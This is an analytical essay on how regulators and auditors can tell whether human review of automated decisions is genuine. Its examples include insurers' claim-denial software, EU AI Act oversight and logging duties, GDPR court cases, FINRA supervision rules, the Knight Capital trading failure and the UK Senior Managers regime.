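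A log of whether the doctor opened the patient's file would be more informative, and doctors would find it harder to pass that check by waiting. An auditor would also want to know how many of the mismatched claims the doctors decided to pay, which Cigna's public account leaves out. A low number would be as ambiguous as the lender's low override rate, but if the doctors had paid none of several hundred thousand mismatched claims, it would be hard to believe they were exercising judgement.

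Appeals are a poor way to count wrong denials. Cigna estimated that only 5% of people would appeal a PxDx denial, and former employees said many patients would rather pay a small bill than fight it. The chair of a congressional committee noted that members of Cigna's Medicare Advantage plans (private plans that replace traditional Medicare) appealed about one in five refusals of advance approval, and that about 80% of the appealed refusals were overturned. Those figures concern a different kind of review, and people who appeal probably have stronger cases than people who don't. Estimating the error rate would require independent doctors to read the files behind a random sample of denials.

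Cigna already had much of the evidence about its doctors' reviews in data that did not depend on their signatures, but it used the data to track productivity. It sent the medical directors a monthly scorecard showing how fast they had cleared PxDx cases.

Journalists, not a regulator, revealed the timings. ProPublica later reported that the congressional committee had asked Cigna for documents, that several state regulators wanted to look more closely, and that two organisations that accredit insurers had opened investigations. Washington State's insurance commissioner said that he and other regulators were searching customer complaints for signs of automatic denials. Complaints are unlikely to reveal many, because patients receive a letter with a doctor's signature and cannot tell how long the doctor spent on the claim.

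### Staff who could not depart from an estimate

At UnitedHealth, the largest US health insurer, the main question is whether staff who did read the files were free to disagree with the software. UnitedHealth's subsidiary NaviHealth owns the software, nH Predict, which estimates how long a patient will need care after leaving hospital. Casey Ross and Bob Herman of STAT, a health news outlet, investigated it in 2023 in a series listed on The Pulitzer Prizes' *Finalist* page. The software uses details such as diagnosis, age, living situation and physical function to find similar people in a database of six million patients, then predicts the patient's needs, length of stay and discharge date.

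Software estimated that Frances Walter, an 85-year-old with a shattered shoulder, would need 16.6 days in a nursing home. Her insurer, which had hired NaviHealth to manage such care, stopped paying on the 17th day. The timing alone doesn't prove that the software decided, because a good estimate would also fall close to the right date. But a NaviHealth medical director had cited the estimate in concluding that she no longer qualified, although her medical notes recorded that she could not dress herself, use the bathroom or push a walker without help. A judge later called the insurer's decision "at best, speculative".

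NaviHealth told STAT that it based coverage decisions on Medicare's criteria and the patient's insurance plan, and that it did not use the tool to make them. It called the tool a guide to help families and clinicians understand what care a patient might need.

STAT's later reporting contradicts this. According to STAT's summary in the Online Journalism Awards entry *Denied by AI*, the company set an overall target of keeping patients' stays within 1% of the days the algorithm projected, and employees who did not follow the projections closely risked losing their jobs.

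An overall target still lets staff extend one patient's stay if they shorten others, but the total can barely exceed the estimates. Suppose a team handles 100 patients with estimates of 15 days each, or 1,500 days in total. The target allows the team to exceed that total by 15 days. Dolores Millam, who broke her leg in 2020, had an estimate of 15 days but stayed for nearly three months, and a judge ordered her insurer to pay for her treatment in full. If her stay was about 80 days, it exceeded her estimate by 65 days, more than four times the whole team's allowance. The target would also prevent staff from correcting an algorithm whose estimates were, say, 10% too low on average.

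Review times would not expose this problem, because a doctor can spend an hour on a file and still feel obliged to follow the estimate. The target is much better evidence, because it comes from the company's management and bears directly on what staff could do. An auditor should ask for performance targets and disciplinary records as well as logs. The auditor could also have independent clinicians estimate some patients' stays without seeing the software's prediction. If their estimates often differed from the software's by several days, but the company's decisions almost never did, staff were probably following the software.

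Families of patients sued UnitedHealth over nH Predict in 2023. In February 2025, a federal court in Minnesota dismissed most of their claims but let them argue that the company had broken its contracts and its duty of good faith. Georgetown Law's litigation tracker lists a scheduling order from 31 March 2026, which suggests the case was still in preparation that spring.

### State laws passed since

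California tightened its rules with SB 1120, which took effect in January 2025. The law covers any "artificial intelligence, algorithm, or other software tool" that an insurer uses to review medical necessity, so Cigna could do little to avoid it by arguing that PxDx is not an algorithm. Software may not deny, delay or modify care on the basis of medical necessity. A licensed professional must make that decision after considering the patient's medical history, individual circumstances and the recommendation of the patient's own clinician.

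SB 1120 also requires insurers to open the software to inspection and to review its performance periodically. These checks could miss the problem at Cigna, because PxDx might match every code correctly while doctors signed denials without reading the files. The law does not require insurers to record how long a doctor spent on a claim, whether the doctor opened the file, or how often doctors rejected the software's recommendation.

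Texas's SB 815, passed in 2025, prohibits the use of an automated decision system to make an adverse decision, even partly, and allows the state's insurance commissioner to audit how companies use such systems. The commissioner could use this power to ask for review times and override rates, but the law does not require companies to provide them routinely.

Arizona's HB 2175, also passed in 2025 and in force since July 2026, addresses batch signing most directly. It requires a medical director to review each denial individually, exercise independent medical judgement and not rely solely on anyone else's recommendation. A doctor who signs 50 denials in ten seconds would struggle to meet that standard. But Arizona doesn't require records of how long reviews take, how often doctors override recommendations or which files they open either, so an inspector may again have only a signature to check.

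All three states also face a difficulty with employer health plans, because ERISA overrides state laws that relate to these plans, except laws that regulate insurance. In the Cigna case, the court considered whether California's older rule on physician review fell within that exception, and let the claim proceed. Insurers may argue that ERISA overrides the newer laws too.

Regulators could catch extreme cases without new technology by asking each insurer how many denials each doctor signed and how many hours that doctor worked. For the Cigna director who signed 121,000 denials in two months, those two numbers would have justified an investigation.

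## Human oversight under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act leaves inspectors with much the same difficulty as the American laws on insurers, because it requires people to supervise certain software but usually doesn't require a record that would show whether they did. The Act entered into force in August 2024. Its most detailed duties concern "high-risk" systems, which include software for hiring, education, credit assessment and law enforcement, as well as AI in regulated products such as medical devices. General-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots, have separate rules.

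If the lender with 500 signed approvals lent to consumers in the EU, its software would probably count as high-risk. The lender would have duties as the "deployer", because it uses the system, and the company that developed the software would have separate duties as the "provider".

### What providers and deployers must do

Article 14 requires providers to design a high-risk system, including its interface, so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The oversight must aim to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety or fundamental rights. A provider can build a measure into the system, such as a stop button, or specify one for the deployer to carry out, such as having two employees review every large loan.

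The provider must enable overseers to understand the system's capacities and limits, watch for anomalies, interpret outputs correctly, disregard or reverse an output, and bring the system to a safe stop. A provider can meet these requirements even if one deployer's staff never reverse an output, because the article mainly concerns what the design makes possible, which auditors call design effectiveness.

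The European Commission's *Article 26* page gives the official text, which requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the necessary support. "Support" could reasonably include enough time, which a reviewer who must decide several hundred cases a day does not have. But the article sets no minimum time or maximum caseload. It also requires deployers to monitor how the system operates, but does not explicitly require them to monitor how well the overseers do their job.

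An inspector can check much of this from a CV, a training certificate and a job description, but some companies may lack even these documents. IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss* lists documentation of human oversight among the common gaps, though it draws on one practitioner's experience, not a survey.

A provider can meet its duty to enable oversight, and automation bias can still undermine that oversight. Article 14 requires the provider to enable overseers to "remain aware" of the bias. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) argues that this puts too much responsibility on providers, because the bias also depends on the deployer's workplace. For example, even if a provider put a warning on every screen, the lender could set targets that leave staff no time to disagree with the software. The paper also questions whether the law should require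 awareness at all or instead regulate the risk of bias directly.

*Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), published by the European Data Protection Supervisor, the privacy regulator for the EU's own institutions, describes experiments in which wrong AI suggestions made clinicians less accurate. In one, 27 radiologists assessed 50 mammograms with suggestions from an AI system. When the suggestions were wrong, the radiologists' accuracy fell significantly, whatever their level of experience. Competence therefore doesn't remove automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output. In another, 220 clinicians chose antidepressants for fictional patients, and chose less accurately when a wrong recommendation came with a simple explanation. Article 14 requires providers to help overseers interpret a system's outputs, but a provider that does this by adding such explanations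 might make overseers more likely to accept a wrong output.

Training can help if it includes the system's failures. The EDPS cites research in which people who had encountered failures during training showed less automation bias. An auditor could therefore learn more by asking whether the lender's course included faulty recommendations, and whether the reviewer found them, than by checking the date on the training certificate.

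### What the logs record

Article 12 requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. According to the European Commission's *Article 12* page, the logs must cover events relevant to identifying risks and substantial modifications, to monitoring the system after its release, and to the deployer's monitoring of its operation. For most systems, the article does not specify which events to log.

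The lender's log might contain the time of each application, the data the software used, its recommendation and the model version. An inspector could use these entries to reconstruct what the software did. But they would not show whether the reviewer opened the applicant's payslips, how long the review took or whether the reviewer changed the recommendation, unless someone had chosen to log those events too. The approval may also take place in the lender's own case-management software, which is probably not part of the high-risk system.

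*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that records of inputs, outputs, timestamps and errors are not enough to comply with Article 12 where people and AI work together. It proposes also logging when a person exercised oversight, when authority passed between person and system, and who owned the final decision. No court has confirmed this interpretation of the law, and one of the paper's two illustrations is an invented hiring process. The proposal would help most if the system itself recorded the reviewer's actions, because adding only another box for the reviewer to tick would again measure documented compliance.

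Under Article 19, providers must keep the automatic logs they control for at least six months, and Article 26 sets the same minimum for deployers. Other laws may require a longer period. Where they don't, a lender may have lawfully deleted the log by the time a loan applicant complains a year later.

Providers could close much of the gap themselves. Deployers must use a system according to its instructions, so a provider could build in a record of reviewers' actions and instruct deployers to keep it switched on. But the provider would have little commercial reason to do so if its customers would rather not create evidence that their staff approve everything. Logging employees' actions in detail also raises privacy questions, and a deployer would need to limit who sees the data and what they use it for.

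### Two people for each biometric match

The Act is much more specific about remote biometric identification, such as comparing faces in a crowd with a database of wanted people. Under Article 14(5), the deployer may not act on a match unless at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. The requirement does not apply in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law considers it disproportionate. Since police and border authorities are among the most likely users, the exception could cover a large share of cases.

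Article 12(3) requires these systems' logs to record at least the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that led to a match, and the identity of the people who verified the result. An inspector can therefore find out who was responsible for a given match and interview them. Article 12 does not require the lender's logs to identify the people who reviewed its system's results.

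But a log with two names does not show that two people checked separately. Suppose that each verifier on average misses 20% of false matches. If their errors are independent, both will miss

0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04, or 4%.

If the second verifier can see the first one's answer and simply copies it half the time, both will miss

0.2 × (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.12, or 12%.

Copying thus triples the number of false matches that get through, but the log looks the same. The EDPS prefers parallel review, in which neither person knows the other's verdict, when the aim is to keep the first judgement from influencing the second.

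Recording each verifier's verdict would make it easier to detect one copying the other. If two verifiers work independently and each catches 80% of false matches, they should disagree on about 32 of every 100. If the deployer's log showed no disagreements over 100 false matches, an auditor could be fairly sure that the two were not working independently. Article 12(3) requires the log to identify the verifiers but not to record their individual verdicts.

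Adding a second overseer can also make both less careful. In a 2026 framework for human oversight, Gaube and colleagues tried out a template for describing who oversees what in four settings. In the hiring setting, which had two designated overseers, they found a risk that each would leave the responsibility to the other. This was an exercise on paper, so it doesn't show how often that happens.

### Postponed duties and unfinished standards

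Few organisations have to comply with these rules yet. The duties for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III, such as credit assessment and hiring, were due to apply from 2 August 2026. A week before that date, an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, came into force and postponed them to 2 December 2027, the National Law Review reports. For AI in products covered by EU safety legislation, the date is now 2 August 2028, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Article 14* page.

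The preamble to the amending law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), gives the delay in preparing technical standards as one reason that complying had become harder than expected. A provider that follows a harmonised standard is legally presumed to meet the requirements the standard covers. Without one, each provider has to work out for itself what "effectively overseen" means, and the authorities may disagree.

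The Omnibus does not change the wording of Articles 12, 14, 19 and 26, but two of its changes affect oversight. First, the text in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) allows the European Commission to limit requirements for AI in certain products, including oversight and logging requirements, where other EU product law gives equal or better protection. The Commission has until 2 August 2027 to specify these cases. Second, the Omnibus softens the general duty on staff knowledge of AI, so organisations need not guarantee any individual's level of knowledge. Deployers of high-risk systems must still assign competent overseers.

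The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC are working on a framework for trustworthy AI. ISO/IEC 42105, an international document on human oversight, was a committee draft in 2025. Even when finished, it would not bring the legal presumption unless the EU adopted it as a harmonised standard. The Omnibus instructs the Commission to request the necessary European standards "without undue delay", which suggests much of the work remains.

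Official guidance has so far dealt mostly with other questions. The law firm Paul, Weiss' *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus* explains that in July 2026 the Commission had draft guidelines on transparency and on which systems count as high-risk. These will help the lender find out whether it has to supervise its software, but not how to prove that it did. AESIA, Spain's AI supervisory agency, has gone further with its *Human Oversight Guideline*, which deals specifically with Article 14. By 2 September 2027, the Commission must also publish guidance and a template for monitoring systems after release, and it could use them to ask for override rates and review times.

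### Checklists and experiments

Whoever writes the standards will have to decide what counts as proof of oversight. The options Langer and colleagues describe range from a checklist to an experiment that measures how many faulty outputs overseers catch.

A checklist is cheap and would probably lead two auditors to the same answer. But it can certify ineffective oversight, because every item can be true of a reviewer who never disagrees with the software. Adding more items does not solve this. Langer and colleagues point out that the possible requirements are endless, from an overseer's skills to the maximum length of a shift, and that nobody has established how often to repeat the assessment.

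An experiment measures what the law is meant to secure, but it needs a great many cases. Suppose researchers want to estimate the share of faulty recommendations that the lender's reviewers catch, and the true figure is 80%. With 100 faulty recommendations, the 95% margin of error is

1.96 × √(0.8 × 0.2 ÷ 100) ≈ 0.08,

or eight percentage points either way. At the lender's fault rate of 0.5%, the researchers would need about 20,000 ordinary recommendations to collect 100 faulty ones. They could instead assemble a test set in which 10% are faulty. That would require 1,000 reviews, or about 83 hours of work at five minutes each. Comparing two interfaces is more expensive still: reliably telling a catch rate of 80% from one of 70% takes about 290 faulty recommendations for each interface.

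The result may not apply to other workplaces or later versions of the software. Langer and colleagues note that for some risks there is no agreed right answer to score against. Fairness, for example, has several definitions that a system cannot satisfy all at once, so researchers would have to choose one before counting an output as unfair.

As a possible compromise, Langer and colleagues suggest starting with a checklist and running an experiment only if the result is unclear. This would save money, but it would miss the most worrying case, poor supervision with excellent paperwork. It would be better to split the work between providers and deployers, as the Act does. To cover design effectiveness, the provider would test once, on a realistic sample of users, whether people can detect the system's faults through its interface. To cover operating effectiveness, each deployer would show that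 its staff work under similar conditions, with comparable training and time per case, and would check a small number of reviews itself. Small firms could afford this because they would not have to run the large experiment.

Before running either test, the parties have to agree on what the overseer should achieve. Gaube and colleagues distinguish three levels, from least to most demanding: taking over when the system fails, detecting its errors, and performing better together with the system than either would alone. A reviewer can reach the second level and still make decisions worse overall. If the lender's reviewer catches 80% of faults but also rejects 1% of sound recommendations, the share of wrong decisions rises from 0.5% to about 1.1%. This reviewer would score well in an experiment that counted only the faults caught.

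Gaube and colleagues also recommend oversight on several timescales. One person may correct individual outputs, while a developer watches for problems that build up over weeks. At the lender, the developer would notice more easily than any one reviewer that none of the 100 reviewers had rejected a recommendation.

Langer and colleagues warn that without concrete standards, almost any arrangement could count as compliant, particularly if auditors accept a justification that the company wrote afterwards. Regulators could reduce that risk by requiring the lender to state in advance what its reviewers should catch and how it will check whether they do.

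### Can oversight rules excuse bad systems?

Ben Green compared government policies and found that people generally could not perform the oversight expected of them. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he also argues that requiring oversight can legitimise flawed or controversial systems. An agency that would hesitate to let unreliable software decide about people may go ahead if an official has to approve each decision. If the official cannot correct the software's errors, the requirement makes the software easier to adopt without adding any protection, and the official can be blamed for the errors.

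Suppose that 5% of a system's recommendations are faulty, and its buyer assumes that reviewers will catch 80% of the faulty ones. The buyer expects 1% of decisions to be faulty and considers that acceptable. If reviewers catch only 20%, then 4% of decisions are faulty. The purchase was possible because of an assumption about reviewers that nobody had to test.

The EDPS describes two similar cases in which staff had the authority to intervene but management made it difficult to use. Between 2014 and 2019, Polish job centres used software to sort unemployed people into three categories that determined how much help they received. Staff could override the result, but they had heavy caseloads and little guidance, and some managers discouraged or prohibited overrides. Australia's Robodebt scheme compared income records and sent debt notices to welfare recipients. Staff were formally responsible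 for reviewing the notices, but many processed them without proper review, under targets that favoured volume.

The AI Act requires human oversight in addition to a sound system, not as a substitute for one. Providers must separately meet requirements on risk management, data quality, accuracy and robustness, and Article 14 describes oversight as a protection particularly against the risks that remain after those steps. A provider that sells a badly inaccurate system breaks the law whether or not anybody reviews its outputs. Abolishing the oversight duty would not improve the software, and it would leave nobody legally required to intervene when the software failed.

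This reply rebuts the claim that oversight rules must excuse bad systems, but they might still do so. The Act requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy without giving a number, so a provider may argue that a less accurate system is appropriate because a person checks it. That argument again relies on the untested assumption that reviewers catch the system's errors. The reply therefore works only if authorities judge the software's accuracy on its own, or require evidence of how many errors reviewers catch before counting human review in the system's favor.

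Green would require agencies to justify using an algorithm and to produce evidence that the proposed oversight works. Both would go to public review before the algorithm could be adopted. Laux has proposed a similar approach for the AI Act, which he calls institutionalised distrust. Because overseers may be biased or mistaken, he would rotate them, involve several people in decisions, publish test results and let affected people go to court.

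Such safeguards can fail if everyone involved shares the organisation's priorities. The EDPS reports an experiment by the European Commission's research centre with 1,400 professionals in human resources and lending. Some received recommendations from a system designed to reduce bias, and others from a system that was not. Participants were no more likely to follow the fair recommendations than the unfair ones, and tended to put the company's interests ahead of fairness. A second reviewer from the same company would probably not have changed that, though a reviewer from outside might have.

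### Token review under the GDPR

Courts have already examined whether human involvement was real in cases under another EU law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). Article 22 of the GDPR, which has applied since 2018, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects. The exceptions, such as decisions necessary for a contract, come with safeguards. For contracts and consent, these include the right to have a human intervene.

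The AI Act requires the lender to ensure human oversight, whereas under Article 22 of the GDPR the lender uses human oversight as a defence, saying that its decisions are not solely automated because an employee makes them. A lender that relies on this defence needs evidence for it, so missing records are a problem for the lender as well as for the inspector.

European data protection authorities have said since 2017 that companies cannot avoid Article 22 of the GDPR by fabricating human involvement. Their guidelines require oversight that is more than "a token gesture", by someone who has the authority and competence to change the decision and who considers all the relevant data. The last condition is the hardest to meet by merely signing off on decisions. Cigna's doctors would have had trouble meeting it because, according to former employees, they did not see the patients' records.

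The EU's Court of Justice went further in December 2023, in a case about Schufa, a German credit agency. Schufa argued that it made no decisions because it only calculated scores, and banks decided whether to lend. The court held that producing a score was an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had found that a poor score led to a refusal in almost all cases. That finding describes a pattern across many loans, so it could be established without observing bank employees at work.

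In April 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled on Uber's deactivation of several drivers' accounts for alleged fraud. The drivers argued that software had made the decisions, while Uber said that employees in its risk team had investigated. A lower court had accepted Uber's argument in 2021, partly because at least two employees had to agree. The appeal court rejected it, holding that Uber had failed to show that the human involvement was much more than symbolic. It noted that Uber had not spoken to the drivers personally and had not explained the employees' qualifications.

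The ruling suggests that following the two-person rule in Article 14(5) of the AI Act may not be enough to prove human oversight. Two Uber employees had to agree, but the court still wanted to know what they contributed. It decided only that Uber had not proved enough, which leaves open what the employees actually did. A company with records of what its reviewers read, whom they contacted and which alerts they dismissed would have had a much better case.

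The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), in a paper that expressly offers no legal interpretation, calls oversight meaningful if a person's active involvement improves the decisions. It recommends regular external audits that examine how far staff depend on the system, whether they form a judgement before seeing its output, and whether they have enough time and feel free to disagree. It also suggests deliberately inserting faults to keep overseers alert, as is done in airport screening. If staff rely heavily on a system's recommendations, the EDPS recommends that organisations treat the system as if it were making the decisions by itself.

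One of its examples is VioGén, a Spanish system that estimates the risk of domestic violence. An external audit found that police officers followed VioGén's recommendation in 95% of cases. Like the lender's override rate, this figure alone does not show how many of the system's errors the officers caught.

Auditors could learn more if some officers recorded their own assessment before seeing the score. Suppose officers who have not yet seen the score agree with it in 75% of cases, while officers who see it at the start agree in 95%. The difference of 20 percentage points would estimate how much the score influences them, provided the two groups handle similar cases. To judge whether that influence is good or bad, an auditor would also have to compare both sets of assessments with what later happened and see which were right more often. That comparison can mislead, because the police protect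 the people they consider most at risk, and successful protection can make a correct warning look like a false alarm.

Some organisations have people review only a sample of a system's decisions, often after they take effect. The EDPS accepts that this may be the only practical option at high volumes, but warns that people outside the sample may suffer errors that nobody notices. Sampling also does little to support a defence under Article 22. If the lender's employees reviewed 5% of loan refusals, the other 95% would be no less automated, however carefully the employees reviewed the sample.

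## Named managers and written procedures in financial firms

The duties and fines in the EU AI Act fall mainly on organisations, so an employee who approves everything without looking faces little personal risk under it. Financial regulators often require firms to name the people who supervise each part of the business, and can punish those people when supervision fails. If the threat works, managers will supervise because their careers depend on it, and regulators will have less need to measure whether they do.

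### American rules for brokers

American brokerage firms must follow the rules of the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private regulator overseen by the federal Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Three of these rules create a chain of supervision from the individual broker to the chief executive.

FINRA's *3110. Supervision* requires each firm to have a system for supervising its staff that is "reasonably designed" to achieve compliance with securities law. The firm must write down its procedures and name a qualified supervisor, called a principal, to be in charge of each type of business. The firm keeps final responsibility for supervision. FINRA's *Regulatory Notice 14-10* (2014) announced this rule and its companion, Rule 3120, which replaced older rules in December 2014.

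Under Rule 3120, designated principals test whether the firm's supervisory procedures are reasonably designed and amend them where necessary. At least once a year, they report the results to senior management, including any significant exceptions. Rule 3130 requires the chief executive to certify annually that the firm has processes to establish, maintain, review, test and modify its procedures. The chief executive must first discuss those processes with the chief compliance officer.

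Suppose a broker illegally promises customers guaranteed returns by email. Under Rule 3110, a supervisor should find the email, and under Rule 3120, a tester should find out if the procedure for reviewing emails is inadequate. The chief executive certifies only that the firm has a process for such testing, so the certificate could be true even if nobody had read the broker's emails all year.

Rule 3110 is unusually specific about what counts as evidence that someone reviewed a message. *FINRA Rule 3110.07*, a summary by Smarsh, which sells message-archiving software, states that the record must identify the reviewer, the message, the date, and what the firm did about any significant regulatory issue the reviewer found. Opening a message does not alone count as reviewing it.

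This is a better standard than a bare signature, but a careless reviewer can still meet it. Someone who opens a message and clicks "reviewed" without reading it automatically supplies the first three items and leaves the fourth blank, as a careful reviewer would after finding nothing wrong. The firm could learn more by checking the archive's timestamps, which would reveal reviews as short as those at Cigna, or by having a second person reread a sample. Complying with Rule 3120 is a good opportunity to make these checks, but the rule does not prescribe them.

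The SEC can also punish individual supervisors who fail "reasonably to supervise" someone who breaks securities law. The Securities Exchange Act gives them a defence with two conditions. The firm must have had procedures that could reasonably be expected to prevent and detect the violation, and the supervisor must have reasonably carried out their duties under those procedures and had no reasonable cause to believe that anyone was ignoring them. A good manual helps to meet the first condition, but the main evidence that the supervisor carried out their duties is often the supervisor's own records.

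### Knight Capital's faulty software

Knight Capital handled about a tenth of trading in US-listed shares. On 1 August 2012, its software sent millions of unintended orders. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) describes what went wrong, in findings that Knight neither admitted nor denied.

The fault was in a program called SMARS, which split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. Knight was adding code to SMARS so that its customers could use a new trading programme at the New York Stock Exchange. The new code reused a setting that had once switched on an old function, Power Peg. Knight had stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left it on its servers. In 2005 Knight moved the code that signalled to Power Peg when an order was complete, and did not retest the function.

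Knight began installing the new code on 27 July 2012. A technician missed one of the eight servers, and Power Peg remained on it. No second technician checked the installation, and Knight had no written procedure requiring a check. Other groups at the firm did have written procedures for installing code.

From about 8:01 a.m. until the market opened at 9:30, an internal system at Knight sent a group of staff 97 emails that referred to SMARS and gave the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, and staff generally did not review them when they arrived. Knight could have used its mail records to prove that the 97 warnings reached employees, but nobody acted on them.

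When the market opened, seven servers worked correctly, but the eighth started Power Peg, which could no longer detect when an order was complete and so kept sending more orders. In about 45 minutes, while trying to fill 212 small customer orders, Knight made over four million trades in 154 stocks. It ended up with about $3.5 billion of unwanted holdings in some stocks and had sold about $3.15 billion of others that it would have to buy back. Knight lost over $460 million.

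When the market opened, some senior staff saw a large position building up in an account that Knight had limited to $2 million. But their monitoring tool did not display the limit, and it did not send automatic alerts or prevent further orders when a position exceeded it. The tool also became slow and inaccurate when trading was heavy. Knight had no clear procedure for when to disconnect a faulty system from the market, so its technicians looked for the problem while SMARS kept trading. In one attempted fix, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked, which caused Power Peg to start on those servers too.

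Knight's staff therefore looked at the right screen at the right time but were poorly equipped to stop the losses. An inspector would have learned little about that weakness from better evidence of their attention. A test could have exposed it by having SMARS send a burst of duplicate orders to a simulated exchange and requiring the staff on duty to respond with their usual tools.

The case also supports written procedures. The SEC concluded that a simple double-check of the installation could have revealed the missed server and prevented the event. A technician is more likely to ask a colleague for a second check if the firm's procedure calls for one, though a written rule that nobody followed would have achieved nothing.

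### What the chief executive certified

Knight was subject to the SEC's market access rule, adopted in 2010 for brokers with direct access to exchanges. The rule requires them to have controls reasonably designed to prevent erroneous orders and orders that exceed set financial limits, and to review regularly how well those controls work. The chief executive must certify each year that the firm's controls and procedures comply with the rule.

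In March 2012, five months before the losses, Knight's chief executive certified that the firm had "processes" to comply with the rule, but not that its controls and procedures did comply. The SEC held that this was a violation, because a firm can have processes without having adequate controls. The agency accepted that the wording was a drafting error the chief executive had not noticed, and that he believed he was certifying compliance.

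The wording resembles FINRA's Rule 3130, which already applied in 2012 and does require the chief executive to certify processes. A sentence that broke the SEC's rule could therefore have come close to satisfying FINRA's. The SEC's version is more useful because a chief executive who must certify that the controls comply has more reason to ask whether anyone has tested them.

Even so, the correct wording would probably have changed nothing at Knight. Before signing, the chief executive received a report containing certificates from eight senior employees. Those certificates had a similar drafting error, but all eight employees believed that Knight complied. The chief executive apparently believed it too, yet the SEC later found the firm's controls inadequate.

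In the reviews behind the signatures, Knight had mainly checked whether controls existed. For its first assessment, it listed its controls and confirmed that they worked as intended, but did not consider what would happen if SMARS malfunctioned. The written description of the controls left out important systems, and staff were still adding some of these systems to it when the chief executive signed. Later reviews followed written procedures. A senior manager approved the work and a compliance analyst rechecked it twice a year, but employees disagreed about whether some of the procedures required them to evaluate the controls or only to note that they existed.

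Knight also had a warning in October 2011, when one of its trading desks mistakenly used data from a weekend test to quote live prices, which cost the firm nearly $7.5 million. Knight fixed that fault but did not consider whether its other systems could send erroneous orders.

Knight agreed to pay $12 million in what SEC (2013) describes as its first enforcement action under the market access rule. The order was against the firm, so it does not directly test whether personal punishment works. But Knight already had a strong financial reason to prevent the accident, since the trading loss was 38 times the penalty. Personal liability can give a manager a reason to look for faults, but it does much less if the manager sincerely believes that colleagues have already looked.

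### Britain's Senior Managers regime

Britain relies more heavily on personal responsibility. After the 2008 financial crisis, a parliamentary commission complained that bank executives had escaped blame by citing collective decisions or their own ignorance. In response, Britain created the Senior Managers and Certification Regime, which has applied to banks since 2016 and now covers most other financial firms. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) and the Bank of England's Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) enforce it.

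National Law Review's *SM&CR Phase 2* (2026) describes the three parts of the UK's Senior Managers and Certification Regime. Regulators must approve people for the most senior roles before they start. Firms must certify each year that other staff who could cause significant harm are fit for their jobs. Basic conduct rules apply to almost everyone.

Each senior manager also has a statement of responsibilities, which sets out the parts of the business they answer for. If the firm breaks a rule, the regulator can look up who was in charge of that area. This solves the problem the commission complained about, because executives can no longer easily claim that the matter was somebody else's job. The statement shows that the firm appointed a supervisor, but not what the supervisor did.

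The regulator can punish a manager under the "duty of responsibility" only if it shows that the firm broke a rule, the manager was responsible for the relevant activity, and the manager did not take the steps someone in that position could reasonably be expected to take to prevent or stop the breach. Parliament originally planned to make managers prove they had taken reasonable steps, but dropped this before the regime began. What is reasonable depends on the circumstances, including what the manager knew or should have known, how they delegated the work, and whether they questioned the reports they received.

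The two regulators have publicly penalised few senior managers. In the first case, in 2018, they fined Jes Staley, then chief executive of Barclays, £642,430 for trying to identify a whistleblower, which concerned his own conduct rather than a failure to supervise others. The PRA addressed a supervision failure in April 2023, when it fined Carlos Abarca, former chief information officer of the bank TSB, £81,620. TSB had moved its customers to a new computer system in April 2018, and many lost access to their accounts. The PRA found that Abarca had not taken reasonable steps to ensure that TSB properly supervised the supplier running the system, including getting sufficient assurance that the supplier was ready.

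The Abarca case shows that regulators can ask whether a manager should have believed the documents in their file. The fine came five years after the failed move.

Penalties would be rare if the threat of punishment worked perfectly, but also if regulators rarely discovered bad supervision or could not prove it, so the small number of penalties does not show how well senior managers supervise. As with the 18 phone users Uber caught, the number of people examined is missing. A regulator could provide it by checking what steps a random sample of senior managers had taken each year, then publishing how many it examined and how many fell short.

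### Can liability replace measurement?

Firms know far more about their risks than regulators do, which leads legislators to impose process duties. The argument for personal liability starts from the same problem. A regulator cannot watch every manager, but each manager can easily find out what is happening in their own department, and liability gives them a reason to do so. Shareholders bear most of a fine on a firm, whereas a personal fine or a ban from the industry falls on the manager who decides how much to supervise. On this view, the regulator needs to examine only the cases that go wrong, because fear of becoming such a case will influence every other manager.

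Some evidence supports this. In a PRA evaluation published in 2020, about 95% of the firms surveyed said the regime was having a positive effect on individual behaviour. But firms had a reason to tell their regulator that a flagship policy was working, and better "behaviour" could mean more careful supervision or more careful record-keeping.

The main objection is that liability is usually tested only after harm. Strictly, the regulator can act on any breach of the rules, whether or not anyone was hurt, but serious failures are much more likely to attract an investigation. For a manager whose department has a low chance of disaster, the threat may then be small. Suppose that the software at the lender with 500 signed approvals has a 2% chance each year of causing a serious breach if the responsible senior manager ignores it, and a 0.5% chance if the manager supervises it closely. After a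 breach, the regulator punishes the manager a quarter of the time, at a cost of £1 million in fines and lost earnings. A manager who ignores the software faces an expected cost of

0.02 × 0.25 × £1,000,000 = £5,000 a year.

Close supervision reduces this to £1,250, so it is worth £3,750 a year to the manager. That would pay for a few days of a well-paid executive's time, which is probably not enough to supervise 100 reviewers.

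The manager has a cheaper option, which is to prepare a defence. Suppose that a file of policies, minutes and signed assurances takes a few hours to assemble and lowers the chance of punishment after a breach from 25% to 10%. The expected cost then falls to

0.02 × 0.10 × £1,000,000 = £2,000 a year.

Keeping the file saves the manager £3,000, or 80% of what close supervision would save, but the chance of a breach remains 2%. Liability has led the manager to produce paperwork, as one would expect from Michael Power's account of auditing.

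The numbers are invented, and a manager who dreads public disgrace may supervise far more than the calculation predicts. The result also depends on the regulator giving credit for a file of policies and minutes. If the regulator asked instead what the manager had found out and changed, the file would no longer lower the chance of punishment. Regulators can therefore weaken the incentive for defensive paperwork, but only if they examine evidence of what managers did, often and publicly enough for other managers to notice.

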